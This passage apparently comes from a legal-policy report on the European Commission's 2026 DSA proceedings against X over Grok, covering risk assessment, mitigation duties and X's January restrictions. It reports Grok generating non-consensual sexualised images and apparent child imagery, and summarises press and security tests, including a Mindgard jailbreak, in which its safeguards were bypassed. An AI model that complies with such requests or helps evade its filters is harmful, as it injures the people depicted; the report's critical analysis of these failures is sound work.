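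She then said that the Commission was examining whether X "may, in any case, be in violation of the DSA", meaning that X might have broken the law even if its new restrictions worked. Eight days earlier, on 12 January, she had threatened to use the DSA if X did not fix Grok, which X could have taken to mean that a quick fix would end the matter. She also told Parliament that platforms must assess the risks of new features such as generative AI, a requirement that became the core of the case six days later.

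Most of the members who spoke wanted the Commission to be firmer. Alexandra Geese, a Green member, said the abuse was continuing. Virginie Joron of the right-wing Patriots group agreed that minors needed protection but argued that banning a tool was not the solution.

### The decision of 26 January

The Commission opened formal proceedings the following Monday. According to its press release, it will investigate whether X:

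- diligently assessed and mitigated the systemic risks of deploying Grok's functions on its platform;
- carried out an ad hoc risk assessment before deploying functions with a critical impact on X's risk profile, and sent the report to the Commission.

The press release lists the provisions that X would have infringed if the Commission proves these failures:

- **Article 34(1)** requires a very large platform to identify, analyse and assess its systemic risks.
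- **Article 34(2)** requires it to consider how parts of the service, such as the recommender system and content moderation, influence those risks.
- **Article 35(1)** requires reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures.
- **Article 42(2)** sets out what a very large platform's transparency reports must contain, such as the number of content moderators for each EU language.

The last of these is puzzling because neither suspected failure concerns the content of transparency reports. The duty to send risk assessment reports to the Commission is in Article 42(4). The press release does not explain the reference, and a mistake seems more likely than a separate suspicion about X's moderators. The discrepancy does not affect the main allegations, but any finding against X would have to be based on the right paragraph.

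The Commission names three kinds of risk. The first is the dissemination of illegal content, such as manipulated sexually explicit images and material that "may amount to child sexual abuse material". The other two are negative effects in relation to gender-based violence and serious negative consequences for physical and mental well-being. The Commission introduces the list with "including", so it may not be exhaustive.

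The case may well reach beyond sexual images. In its press release, the Commission says X has deployed Grok "in various ways" since 2024, for example to generate text and to add context to users' posts. On 27 January Virkkunen said that the Commission was also analysing risks other than those from the image feature (Armangau and Mc Mahon, 2026, *Virkkunen warns X of ‘clear obligations’ amid EU investigation into Grok*). Grok's antisemitic posts are an obvious candidate, given the request of September 2025.

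The Commission also wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised, exposing citizens in the EU to serious harm". It was tentatively saying that harm had occurred, not only that it was possible. The press release gives no number of images or victims in the EU to support this. Whether X broke the law is a separate question, and the Commission added that opening proceedings does not prejudge the outcome.

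Heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reported as fact that X had not carried out a risk assessment before integrating Grok, but according to the press release, the Commission still has to investigate whether X did so.

The press release also describes Grok as "developed by the provider of X". xAI developed Grok, so the description is accurate only if the Commission treats xAI and X's Irish company as one group.

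Virkkunen's statement that day was more pointed than the legal text. In the Commission's version, she said the investigation would determine whether X had met its obligations or had treated the rights of European citizens "as collateral damage of its service". Press versions of her statement differ. The Commission's text begins "Sexual deepfakes of women and children", while Bloomberg's *Musk's X Probed by EU Over Grok's Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) has "Non-consensual sexual deepfakes".

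In a separate statement to the news agency AFP, von der Leyen said that Europe would not let technology companies "violate and monetise" consent and child protection, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Europe 'will not tolerate unthinkable behaviour' on tech platforms*. Only the Commission's formal decisions count in the case, though her statement sounds like a verdict on X.

### What the opening changed

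Having opened the investigation, the Commission can now adopt a non-compliance decision, its final finding of a breach, over Grok. It can also accept binding commitments from X to remedy the problem. It can gather evidence through further requests for information, interviews and inspections. It could already send X questions and order it to keep documents. The opening gave X no new duties, and X already had to assess and mitigate its risks. The Commission promised to investigate "as a matter of priority" but set no deadline.

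The Commission did not order X to change Grok, but said it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service". Heise reported that the Commission saw no need for immediate action because X had repeatedly tried to adjust its filters. Virkkunen said the next day that X had been "in dialogue" with the Commission's staff.

Opening the proceedings also ended national regulators' DSA powers over the suspected breaches. Arcom had previously had limited scope to pursue the French ministers' complaint about X's risk management as its own DSA case, and it could now no longer do so.

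This rule applies only to the DSA. The Paris prosecutors could continue their criminal investigation, data protection authorities could apply their own rules, and victims could still sue.

### The switch to a Grok-based recommender system

In the other half of the decision, the Commission extended the case it had opened against X on 18 December 2023. This half concerns how X chooses which posts to show people. Part of the 2023 case ended in December 2025 with the €120 million fine over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. The Commission was still investigating how X handles reports of illegal content, what it does against illegal content such as terrorist material, and the risks of its recommender system.

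The Commission had been collecting evidence on X's recommender system since at least January 2025, when it issued the first retention order and asked X for internal documents about the system and any recent changes to it. It also asked for access to some of X's technical interfaces so that it could examine content moderation and the spread of posts directly. CADE links these steps to concerns that X was amplifying political content before elections in Germany.

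The extended case covers all the systemic risks associated with X's recommender systems, including the impact of what the Commission called a "recently announced switch to a Grok-based recommender system". On 20 January, six days before the decision, X published the code behind its "For You" feed, the stream of posts it selects for each user. The code is on GitHub under xAI's account.

According to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, the code shows that posts are now ranked by a Grok-powered transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. The new system uses predictions learned from data instead of features that engineers designed by hand. PPC Land also reports that the Grok model replaced complex rules on toxic content with simpler feedback based on user reports.

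If that description is right, the feed may recognise some harmful posts only after people have seen and reported them. The Commission could reasonably worry about this, but PPC Land provides no measurements of how the change affected what users saw. Publishing the code can help outsiders understand how the feed works, but it doesn't show that X complied with the DSA. The Commission is asking whether X assessed the feed's risks and took suitable measures against them.

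The feed question is separate from the deepfakes, though both involve Grok. Grok makes a new image when a user asks @grok to edit a photo, while the Grok-based model that ranks the feed only selects which existing posts, on any subject, each user sees. The Commission would still have had the same questions about the feed if X had removed image editing completely in January.

X's recommender system can spread a deepfake to people who would not otherwise have seen it, so a proper assessment of Grok's image functions would have to consider that system as well. But because the recommender system falls under the 2023 case and the images under the new one, the Commission could decide either case without waiting for the other.

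## Whether X assessed Grok's risks before deploying it

The European Commission suspects that X launched Grok's functions without first doing the required ad hoc risk assessment. X has published three annual risk reports, and according to Vergnolle none mentions Grok. But X may have written an assessment without publishing it, so the public record doesn't show whether X assessed the risks before launch.

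### The steps of an Article 34 assessment

Under Article 34, a very large platform must first identify the systemic risks that stem from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems", or from how people use the service, so misuse by users counts. *Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026) recounts that X initially responded to the outcry by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X may be right to punish those users, but it still had to assess the risk that they would misuse Grok in this way.

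The risks fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and the rights of the child;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm in relation to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

Sexual deepfakes clearly involve all of these except the third.

Article 34(2) then requires the platform to examine its recommender systems "and any other relevant algorithmic system", a phrase that easily covers an image generator. The platform must examine its content moderation, its terms of service and how it enforces them, its advertising systems and its data practices. It must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service and the possibility that illegal content will spread quickly and widely.

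A platform assessing a risk considers both how severe and how likely the harm is. Under Recital 79, it could ask how many people the harm might affect, whether it is irreversible and how hard it would be to repair. A rare harm can therefore need attention. Images of apparent children made up a small share of Grok's output, but the damage to a child is severe, and nobody can reliably withdraw an image once others have copied it.

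A platform's risk assessment must be specific to its own service. The platform must carry out an assessment before launching a function only if the function is "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks, and the DSA does not define "critical". The word "likely" makes the test depend on what the platform could expect at launch, so the surge of January 2026 does not by itself prove that X should have foreseen it.

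### Sending the report to the Commission

Article 42(4) requires the platform to send its risk assessment report to the Commission and the home regulator without undue delay after completing it. The platform then has three months from receiving its annual audit report to publish the risk assessment report, and it may remove confidential information from the public version.

X's *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023) is dated September 2023, but X did not publish it until 27 November 2024, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) dates the first audit report to 27 August 2024, exactly three months before that publication. Before X published the risk report, the Commission had presumed it was confidential. The Ombudsman called that presumption maladministration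 in preliminary views sent on 15 November 2024.

Outsiders therefore cannot conclude from X's silence that no ad hoc report on Grok exists. But the Commission should have any such report in its files, and it presumably checked them before announcing its suspicion. Most likely, X either sent nothing or sent something the Commission did not accept as an assessment of the relevant functions.

Article 42(4) appears to cover both annual and ad hoc risk assessments, because it refers to the risk assessment under Article 34, which requires both, without distinguishing between them. X could argue that it covers only annual reports, since it ties publication to the annual audit, but that argument looks weak. X must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years, so any from August 2024 should still exist.

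### Which Grok launches needed a prior assessment

The Commission refers to Grok's "functionalities" without giving dates. X introduced them in stages, and it knew more at each stage.

| Launch | What became possible | New warnings by then |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2024 | Subscribers could generate images | Deepfakes of Taylor Swift on X; the Commission's questions about generative AI |
| 6–9 December 2024 | All users could use Grok free, within limits; xAI introduced its own image model | None of comparable weight |
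| March 2025 | Users could upload a photograph and have Grok alter it | None of comparable weight |
| December 2025 | Web users could edit any image on X with a visible button | "Remove her clothes" requests; a letter from civil society groups |

By August 2024, X had already dealt with AI-made sexual images on its platform. Fake nude images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread there in January. X's second report (2024), which has the same title as the first, describes X's response. Staff searched for the images until 21 February, removed posts and suspended accounts, and X temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name. X then told its moderators how to apply its rules to AI deepfakes, and extended its harassment guidelines to cover unwanted sexualisation with AI. It had also attended an EU ministerial meeting on generative AI and child sexual exploitation.

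X completed that report in August 2024, the same month it gave subscribers an image generator. It can hardly claim it didn't know how people misuse such tools. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* calls non-consensual pornographic imagery a well-documented risk of generative AI.

X probably had to assess the risks before the August 2024 launch, but it has an arguable case that it did not have to. It could know of a risk without expecting the launch to have a critical impact on it. Only paying subscribers could generate images, and they worked from text descriptions, which may produce a likeness of a celebrity but not usually one of a neighbour or classmate. X may also have trusted its filters to block nudity.

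Free access in December 2024 weakened that case by opening the tool to a platform with more than 94 million monthly users in the EU. Photo editing in March 2025 weakened it much further, because a user then needed only a photograph to target a private person, and X was already full of photographs. Of all the launches, this one was the most likely to have a critical impact on the risk of sexual deepfakes.

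X's argument that it was launching nothing new is strongest for the December 2025 button, because the mobile app had offered the same editing since at least April. But Article 34 concerns a function's effect on risk, and making a tool visible on every image can increase misuse more than a technical advance does. X also had its clearest warning before this launch. Besides the misuse in May and the letter in August, the Commission and national regulators had published their first report on systemic risks, which found that generative AI often worsened those risks, according to Creatives Unite's *First DSA Report Points to Key Systemic Risks on Large Online Platforms* (2025).

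The Commission needs to prove that X skipped a required assessment for only one of these launches. MediaLaws suggests the case could clarify that building generative AI into a platform's core functions "automatically triggers" a further assessment. That would go beyond the text of Article 34, which requires a further assessment only when a feature is likely to have a critical impact. A tool that translates posts, for example, might not have such an impact.

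According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small makes it less likely that xAI tested each launch thoroughly, but X has its own safety staff, who may have done the work.

### Generative AI in X's reports

X's third annual report (X, 2025) assessed the period from July 2024 to June 2025, so it should have covered Grok's image generation, free access and photo editing, as well as the first "remove her clothes" requests. The published text never mentions Grok, even in its list of X's features, which includes posts, Community Notes, audio rooms called Spaces, Communities and live video.

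In the report, X treats generative AI only as an outside trend. It writes that wider use of such tools makes people more likely to create illegal content, "which may then be disseminated on our Platform". It makes the same point about gender-based violence and adds that "a few incidents", on X and elsewhere, had demonstrated the danger, but it does not identify them. X responds by applying the same rules to AI-generated content whatever its source.

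This describes X as a site where users post AI images. It leaves out that X also offered Grok, the tool that made them, in some cases through an account that posted the results itself. A rule on what users may post also does little to limit what Grok will produce.

X removed many figures and some passages, including its plans for further action on illegal content, from the public version, so the Commission's copy could contain something about Grok. But it would be strange for X to keep a whole assessment of Grok confidential while openly discussing the risks of its other features.

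Vergnolle correctly counts three reports, but the first two are weaker evidence. X wrote the first about two months before xAI released Grok. The second describes the service as of 30 June 2024, when Grok had been available in the EU for six weeks and could not yet make images. Therefore, only the third report's omission of Grok's image functions is significant.

In both the 2024 and 2025 reports, X says it has "incorporated and followed" a process for identifying functions likely to have a critical impact and assessing them in advance, but it gives no example of a function that went through this process. If Grok did, X either concluded that no launch was critical or produced an assessment that it should have sent to the Commission. X would have to justify that conclusion, but it could prove that it made an assessment by producing the document.

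### How X rated the spread of CSAM as a low risk

X first estimates a risk as if it had no safeguards. It combines the probability of the harm with its severity, which depends on how grave the harm is, how many EU users it reaches and whether it can be repaired. X then grades its safeguards, with "managed" ranking above "defined", and multiplies the risk score by the safeguard score to get the remaining risk.

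| Risk in X's 2025 report | Probability | Severity | Risk without safeguards | Safeguards | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of CSAM | Likely to almost certain | High | High | Managed | Low |
| Gender-based violence | Likely | High | High | Defined | Medium |
| Harm to minors on X | Possible | High | Medium | Managed | Low |

Vergnolle finds it striking that X calls CSAM "a highly adversarial area" yet rates the risk of its spread as low. X's method allows both, since good safeguards can reduce a serious risk to a small one, but the low rating then depends heavily on how X grades its safeguards. CSAM and gender-based violence have the same rating before safeguards are considered. CSAM ends up low and gender-based violence medium because X gives its CSAM safeguards a better grade.

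Some of those safeguards are poorly suited to Grok. X checks uploaded images against a list of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known abuse material, and adds hashes of new material it finds. A picture that Grok has just generated is not on that list. X has other detection tools, some described only in redacted passages, and its rules ban computer-generated abuse material. But the public text contains no sign that X tested any of these safeguards on images generated by Grok.

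X also used user reports to estimate the reach of CSAM, which it rated as moderate because people reported CSAM less often than other violations. X admits that user reports are an imperfect measure. They cannot be used to assess a function before it launches. In 2025 X also wrote that no particular incident had changed its risk profile for CSAM over the year, repeating a sentence it had used in 2024.

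X's own account is more damaging on adult victims. X states in both reports that it has "no proactive enforcement" for non-consensual nudity, which is why it graded its safeguards against gender-based violence as only "defined". X therefore gave Grok the ability to alter photographs of real people while, by its own account, it was not actively looking for non-consensual nudity. In that period X did connect its systems to StopNCII, a service that uses fingerprints of intimate images to block them, but someone must first create the fingerprint, which a victim cannot do before the deepfake exists.

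Vergnolle also criticizes X for treating the protection of minors narrowly, as a matter of checking users' ages and controlling what minors can access. The 2025 report largely supports this criticism. X bases its estimate of the probability of harm partly on the number of minors who use the service. It counted 381,592 logged-in monthly users under 18 in the EU, or 0.6% of the total, based on the ages users declared. But someone can upload a child's photograph even if the child has no account. X covers sexual images of children in a separate chapter on CSAM, but it did not consider in either chapter that its own tool might make them.

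### Why the auditors did not settle the matter

A very large platform must pay for an independent audit of its DSA compliance every year. X names FTI Consulting as its first auditor, for the year to 23 August 2024. Grok began generating images only nine days before that period ended, so the audit could have examined very little of the function's use.

The accountancy firm BDO audited the next period, from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) reaches no conclusion on Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1), which cover assessing and mitigating risk. BDO left these and seven other provisions aside because the Commission was already investigating X over them. BDO said it could not get enough information about the reasons for the proceedings to design proper tests.

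BDO's overall opinion was negative only because of those ten gaps. Without them it would have been "positive with comments", so the negative opinion is not evidence that X mishandled Grok. The Commission's slow 2023 case inadvertently removed an independent check on X's risk assessments while X was adding most of Grok's image functions.

### Whether X had to assess every form of Grok

Vergnolle argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a "related system". She presumably means the forms Yaşar describes: the public @grok account, the private chatbot inside X, and the standalone website and app.

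Yaşar gives several reasons for a broad reading. The DSA does not define "related system", and under recital 84, platforms should focus on the systems "or other elements that may contribute to the risks". The law's examples, such as recommender systems, predate generative AI and are not exhaustive. Recital 118 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act also indicates that the DSA's risk rules cover AI models embedded in very large platforms. Musk himself said that the 2025 merger of xAI and X would combine their "data, models, compute, distribution and talent".

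If Grok is a related system, X must assess more than the posts that appear on its platform. The assessment should also cover how the chatbot works and the model that generates the images, and X may have to change both the chatbot and the model to reduce the risks.

Yaşar also acknowledges that legislators wrote the DSA mainly for intermediaries that carry other people's content, and that material a platform generates itself does not fit that scheme well. X can also point out that ChatGPT has its own designation, which makes it harder to treat another standalone chatbot as part of a social network.

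These doubts matter little for the @grok account, because it publishes on X. They matter only slightly more for the private chatbot inside X. Its pictures may stay private at first, but users can post its output directly to X, so it contributes to what spreads there.

The standalone Grok app is different from the Grok built into X. People can upload images made in the app to X, but they can do the same with images made in Photoshop or any nudifier program. If that were enough to require a risk assessment, X would have to assess all of those tools too. Unlike them, the app has the same owner as X and uses the same model as the built-in Grok, but this does not explain how an image that never leaves the app could be a risk stemming from X.

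A middle position seems more convincing, in which X must assess the image model behind @grok because it is an algorithmic system that contributes to risks on X. X must also consider images from the standalone app that end up on X, but it need not assess every private use of the app. On this reading, the Commission could require safeguards in a shared model that also protect people from users of the standalone app, but it could not base a finding on explicit images that stayed in the app.

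Vergnolle's strongest criticism is that X decided for itself what to leave out of its risk assessment. Whatever the app's status, X had no good reason to omit the two forms of Grok inside its own service. She asks the Commission to draw "clear red lines" on related systems, but it could decide this case on those two forms alone, without drawing those lines.

### The standard in the Temu, Meta and TikTok cases

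The Commission's other cases indicate how good a risk assessment has to be. In a final decision, it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million after finding that the company had based its risk assessment on general information about the sector rather than on its own marketplace. The Commission's findings against Meta and TikTok in late 2026 are provisional.

The Meta case concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission says that Meta did not properly assess the severity and probability of the risk. It also says that Meta paid too little attention to tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos or pictures of public figures who appear to have profited from an investment. The Commission adds that Meta seems not to have learned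 from experience, even though the risk remained largely unchanged over its first four annual reports.

On 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objected to the design of a feed that recommends more of whatever subject a user shows interest in, even when the subject is sadness or body image. The preliminary findings cover both TikTok's risk assessment and its mitigation measures.

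Much of this reasoning applies to Grok. Like the sector-wide information in Temu's assessment, X's remarks on the "general uptake" of generative AI could appear in any platform's report. X did use its own data on removals and user reports elsewhere, so its assessment as a whole was less generic. The requests to undress women closely resemble the known tactics that Meta neglected, since they had a recognisable wording and the press had covered them by May 2025. If a platform must learn from experience, the Taylor Swift incident should have informed X's decisions about its own image generator.

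The TikTok findings are less relevant to the deepfakes because they concern a recommender system. They support the general idea that a platform must examine how a feature behaves as designed, which would include Grok's public replies. But they apply more closely to the part of the Commission's investigation that covers X's own recommender system.

Some of the reasoning does not apply to X. Meta had four annual reports in which to deal with scam advertisements, whereas X had published only one covering Grok's image functions when the surge began. The three cases also concern how well platforms assessed their existing services, while the Commission suspects X of launching new functions without any prior assessment. The Commission's closest precedent, its case over the rewards app TikTok Lite, ended in commitments rather than a finding of a breach.

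It is easier to prove that X made no risk assessment than that it made a poor one, but the Commission must first show that a launch was likely to have a critical impact. The Temu, Meta and TikTok cases are of little help in showing this.

The annual duty has no such threshold. X had to assess the systemic risks of its service in 2025 whether or not any single Grok launch had been critical, and by then Grok had been altering photographs on the platform for months. On the public evidence, this is the Commission's safer argument. X should by now have completed a fourth report, for the year to June 2026, which would have to address the surge, but even a thorough report could not replace an assessment that X owed before launch.

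## Whether X's restrictions reduced the risk

X must also reduce the risks it identifies. It restricted Grok's image functions several times in January 2026, and the @grok account then posted far fewer sexualised images. But standalone Grok and some of Grok's functions inside X kept producing them, and journalists were still finding sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June.

### What Article 35 requires

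Under Article 35 of the DSA, a very large platform must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, tailored to the risks it found in its assessment. Permanently removing every image function from X would be effective but probably disproportionate, because many people use Grok to make harmless pictures. A warning to users is proportionate, but it isn't effective if they ignore it. The platform must also consider how its measures affect fundamental rights, which here include users' freedom of expression and the privacy and dignity of the people in the photographs.

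In the text that the Council of the European Union (2022) published, Article 35 lists 11 kinds of measure that a platform "may" take. The most relevant to Grok are:

- changing the design or features of the service, for example by removing an edit button;
- changing the terms of service and how the platform enforces them;
- moderating content faster, including removing "cyber violence" that people report;
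- testing and adapting algorithms;
- strengthening internal resources, testing and supervision;
- protecting the rights of the child;
- clearly marking realistic images that someone has generated or manipulated.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, many people see Article 35's measure on labelling deepfakes as the DSA's main provision on them. The firm reads the DSA as making a label, not removal, the principal remedy for a deceptive deepfake that breaks no national law. A label works better for a faked political speech than for a picture that digitally undresses a woman without her consent, because the picture humiliates her even if every viewer knows it is fake. Most viewers of @grok's replies did know, since an AI account had posted them. Article 35 does not rank labels above the other measures, so X could not rely on labels alone to deal with gender-based violence.

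AI Forensics distinguishes between moderating a platform and moderating a chatbot. A platform mostly takes content down after a user has posted it and someone has reported it. A chatbot's provider can also act earlier, by training the model to refuse, blocking a request or checking the finished image before releasing it. These safeguards matter most for the @grok account, because it publishes an image as soon as it makes one.

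The word "tailored" also ties Article 35 to the risk assessment. If X never assessed Grok's image functions, it will struggle to show that it tailored any measure to them.

### The restrictions X announced

On 2 January the @grok account posted that there had been a "failure of safeguards" and that a fix was under way. But X and xAI apparently did not switch off the image generator, even temporarily, according to heise online's *X fails to intervene*. A short suspension would have been easy to defend as proportionate and would probably have prevented most of the surge.

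| Date | Restriction | Where it applied | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying users could get images | @grok's replies | Paying users; the edit button; the Grok tab on X; standalone Grok |
| 14 January | Nobody could edit real people into revealing clothing | The @grok account, worldwide | The Grok tab on X; standalone Grok |
| 14 January | Nobody could make images of real people in bikinis or underwear | The @grok account and Grok in X, in countries where such images are illegal | Grok in X in all other countries; standalone Grok |
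| By 19 March | Only paying subscribers could make images | The standalone website and app | Paying subscribers |

The first restriction limited @grok's image replies to subscribers paying $8 a month, according to NPR (2026). On the same day, The Verge's *The latest on Grok’s gross AI deepfakes problem* (2026) reported that any X user could still make sexualised images with Grok's editing tools. Horvath, reporting for NBC News, found that @grok seemed to have stopped making sexualised deepfakes in its replies, but that the Grok tab on X, the app and the website still removed clothing from photographs of people who had not consented.

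xAI's reason for the paywall was to prevent anonymous users from abusing the tool, according to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. There is something to this, because a payment makes a user easier to trace and a second account more expensive. But a paywall does nothing about subscribers who want such images. AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

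On 14 January, Kapoor reports, X went further and said that the @grok account would no longer alter photographs of real people to put them in bikinis or other revealing clothes, even for subscribers. It also said it now blocked all users from generating such images through @grok or "Grok in X" in "those jurisdictions where it's illegal", which it did not name.

Blocking by country is a poor fit for the DSA, which also requires X to reduce the risks from images that are lawful in a given country. People in a country with the block could also still see images made elsewhere and posted on X. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said only that the Commission would "carefully assess" whether X's changes protected people in the EU.

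### What changed on the @grok account

AI Forensics measured the account's output before and after the first restrictions. Between 25 December and 1 January, about half of the images in its sample showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%.

The total number of images probably fell as well. Verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, generated 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If they continued at the same rate and nobody subscribed in order to use Grok, total output would have dropped to 22% of its earlier level, and images of people in minimal attire to at most 0.22 × 10/53, or about 4%. X has not published the figures needed to check these assumptions, and new subscribers would make the drop smaller. The reduction would still be large if the true figure were several times higher than 4%.

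The announcement of 14 January cannot have caused most of this drop, because AI Forensics took its second measurement on 13 and 14 January. The paywall and some unannounced filtering are more likely causes. NPR's review of public images found that Grok had stopped showing scantily clad women "several days into 2026", though it sometimes still produced men in bikinis. The change probably came on 8 January or later, because Genevieve Oh still counted thousands of sexualised images an hour on 7 January.

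X can therefore argue that its measures worked on the part of Grok that the DSA most clearly covers. But the same evidence also helps the Commission, because it shows X could have reduced the risk within days if it had acted sooner.

### Press tests of the rest of Grok

X's restrictions performed much worse in tests of Grok's other functions. TechSpot (2026) relayed reports that users could easily get around the 14 January restriction. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* found some new safeguards on X, but its own tests and those of other journalists and researchers still produced undressing images and pornographic content on Grok's standalone app and website. Some users complained that they could no longer make what they had made before, so xAI may have tightened the restrictions on standalone Grok a little.

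A reporter for The Verge tested Grok with photographs of himself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok removed his clothing for free on the app, on the website and through the chatbot inside X. He did not need an account to use it on the website. The test was small and involved only one man's photographs, but it suggests that X or xAI had designed some of the safeguards for images of women.

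The largest press test was by nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women, in the US and the UK. As Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) explains, they wanted to know whether Grok would make sexualised images when told that the person had not consented. They uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and invented stories about who was in them. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the agency's full account, gives the results:

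| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. Grok answered only seven requests in the whole test with a message calling them inappropriate. When it failed to produce the requested image in other cases, it sometimes returned an error message or a picture of a different person.

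The lower share in the second round may be due to chance. If the true success rate had been the same in both rounds, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. The reporters chose their own prompts, so the percentages do not show how often Grok complied with ordinary users' requests. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any.

Reuters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. This comparison probably hurts X's case more than the percentages do, because Article 35 requires reasonable measures and X would struggle to argue that a safeguard is unreasonable or too difficult when three competitors already have it.

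Only one of these tests tried an EU location. On 26 January, the day the Commission opened its case, CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) reported that Grok had put a consenting reporter in a transparent bikini, both on the standalone app and through the tool for verified users on X. The journalists worked in the UK but also set their apparent location to Belgium and to the US, and Grok complied each time. Either X did not count Belgium among the countries where such images are illegal, or the block failed.

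A Commission spokesperson told CBS News that the investigation concerned X's integration of Grok, not the standalone app. Associated Press' *European Union opens investigation into Musk's AI chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes* (2026) described the same limit. If the Commission keeps to this position, its case will exclude much of the strongest evidence that Grok's safeguards failed. The tests by CBS News and The Verge would still count because both also found failures when using Grok within X.

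AI Forensics calls the result "regulatory arbitrage", because the company can respond to growing pressure on X by restricting Grok there while leaving the same capability available on Grok.com. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images made with Grok Imagine, the image and video generator, that appeared to show minors. AI Forensics says it reported them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation whose reports of illegal content must be handled first by platforms.

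### Images that were already on X

Restricting new images did not remove the old ones. Gilmour (2026) reported in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of apparent children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible in posts on X on 15 January. Each image was at least a week old by then.

For a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval around 29% is about 20% to 38%. If the sample was representative, each image in it represents about 231 on X, so roughly 6,700 such images would still have been accessible. The other 72 were no longer publicly visible, but X may not have removed them, because users can delete their own posts and @grok's replies can disappear for other reasons. According to Engadget, the images remained available at their direct web addresses even after the posts were gone.

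X was unusually well placed to find these pictures because a single account belonging to X had published all of them. Platforms normally have to search for illegal material among the posts of millions of users. X could have reviewed that account's posts from late December and early January without waiting for reports.

### Evidence from February to July

By 19 March xAI had limited Grok Imagine to paying subscribers on both the standalone website and the app. This was the first broad restriction on standalone Grok, but it has the same weakness as the January paywall. No published measurement shows its effect.

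Fontana and colleagues found that Grok was still fulfilling some explicit requests for intimate images of real people in February and March. In April, NBC News reported in *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* that it had found dozens of sexualised AI images of real women posted to X over the previous month. That is far fewer than the thousands an hour in early January, but the journalists were looking for examples and did not estimate a total.

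In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) described a review of hundreds of public Grok Imagine links. Dozens led to sexualised images or videos, including some that users had made without the subject's consent. Some of the material was photorealistic, and those depicted included several celebrities and the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The pages didn't show when the images were made, so some may have been older than the restrictions. But they were still online, and users had shared some of the links on X in the days before publication.

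After WIRED contacted the companies, the explicit material became unavailable on Grok's website and X took down the posts for breaking its rules. X and xAI could evidently remove such images quickly when a journalist pointed them out. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that instructions for defeating the safeguards were circulating publicly, where xAI's staff could have found them. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told WIRED that Grok and X had made some changes but not reached the standard of other mainstream tools.

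The only published test from the second half of 2026 appears to be by the security company Mindgard. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that Mindgard had bypassed Grok's safeguards and obtained images of nude women and bloody body parts. This shows the filters were still unreliable, but it is weaker evidence about deepfakes because Axios does not say the images showed real people. Grok's terms of service warn that suggestive requests may lead to responses involving "sexual situations, or violence".

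Nobody seems to have repeated AI Forensics' measurement of the @grok account since January, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted to the end of the year.

### The defence by X and Musk

X's safety team first responded publicly on 3 January, saying that X removes illegal content such as CSAM, permanently bans the accounts involved and cooperates with governments and the police. It also warned that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be treated the same as those who upload it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the response contained no apology for how Grok worked and no plan to change it.

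X's later statements were firmer. In mid-January it said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content, and that it reported accounts seeking child abuse material to the police where necessary. In April it said it strictly prohibited users from making non-consensual explicit deepfakes and "from using our tools to undress real people". xAI mostly sent the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies" in reply to journalists' questions.

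X is right that the users who asked for these images are responsible for what they did, and enforcing terms of service is one of the measures in Article 35. But enforcement has two weaknesses as the main response to Grok. It comes after the @grok account has published the picture, and in its first statement X threatened only users who made illegal content, which leaves out many humiliating but lawful edits. AI Forensics also notes that users did not have to trick Grok in December, because simple requests were enough. X therefore cannot treat the misuse as something only its users could prevent.

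There is also some evidence that X did not always apply its "zero tolerance". *Sexualized images on X*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says that the group reported a sexualised post and X replied that it did not break its rules. One reported post reveals little about X's moderation as a whole, and AlgorithmWatch says that X has blocked it from doing the research that could reveal more.

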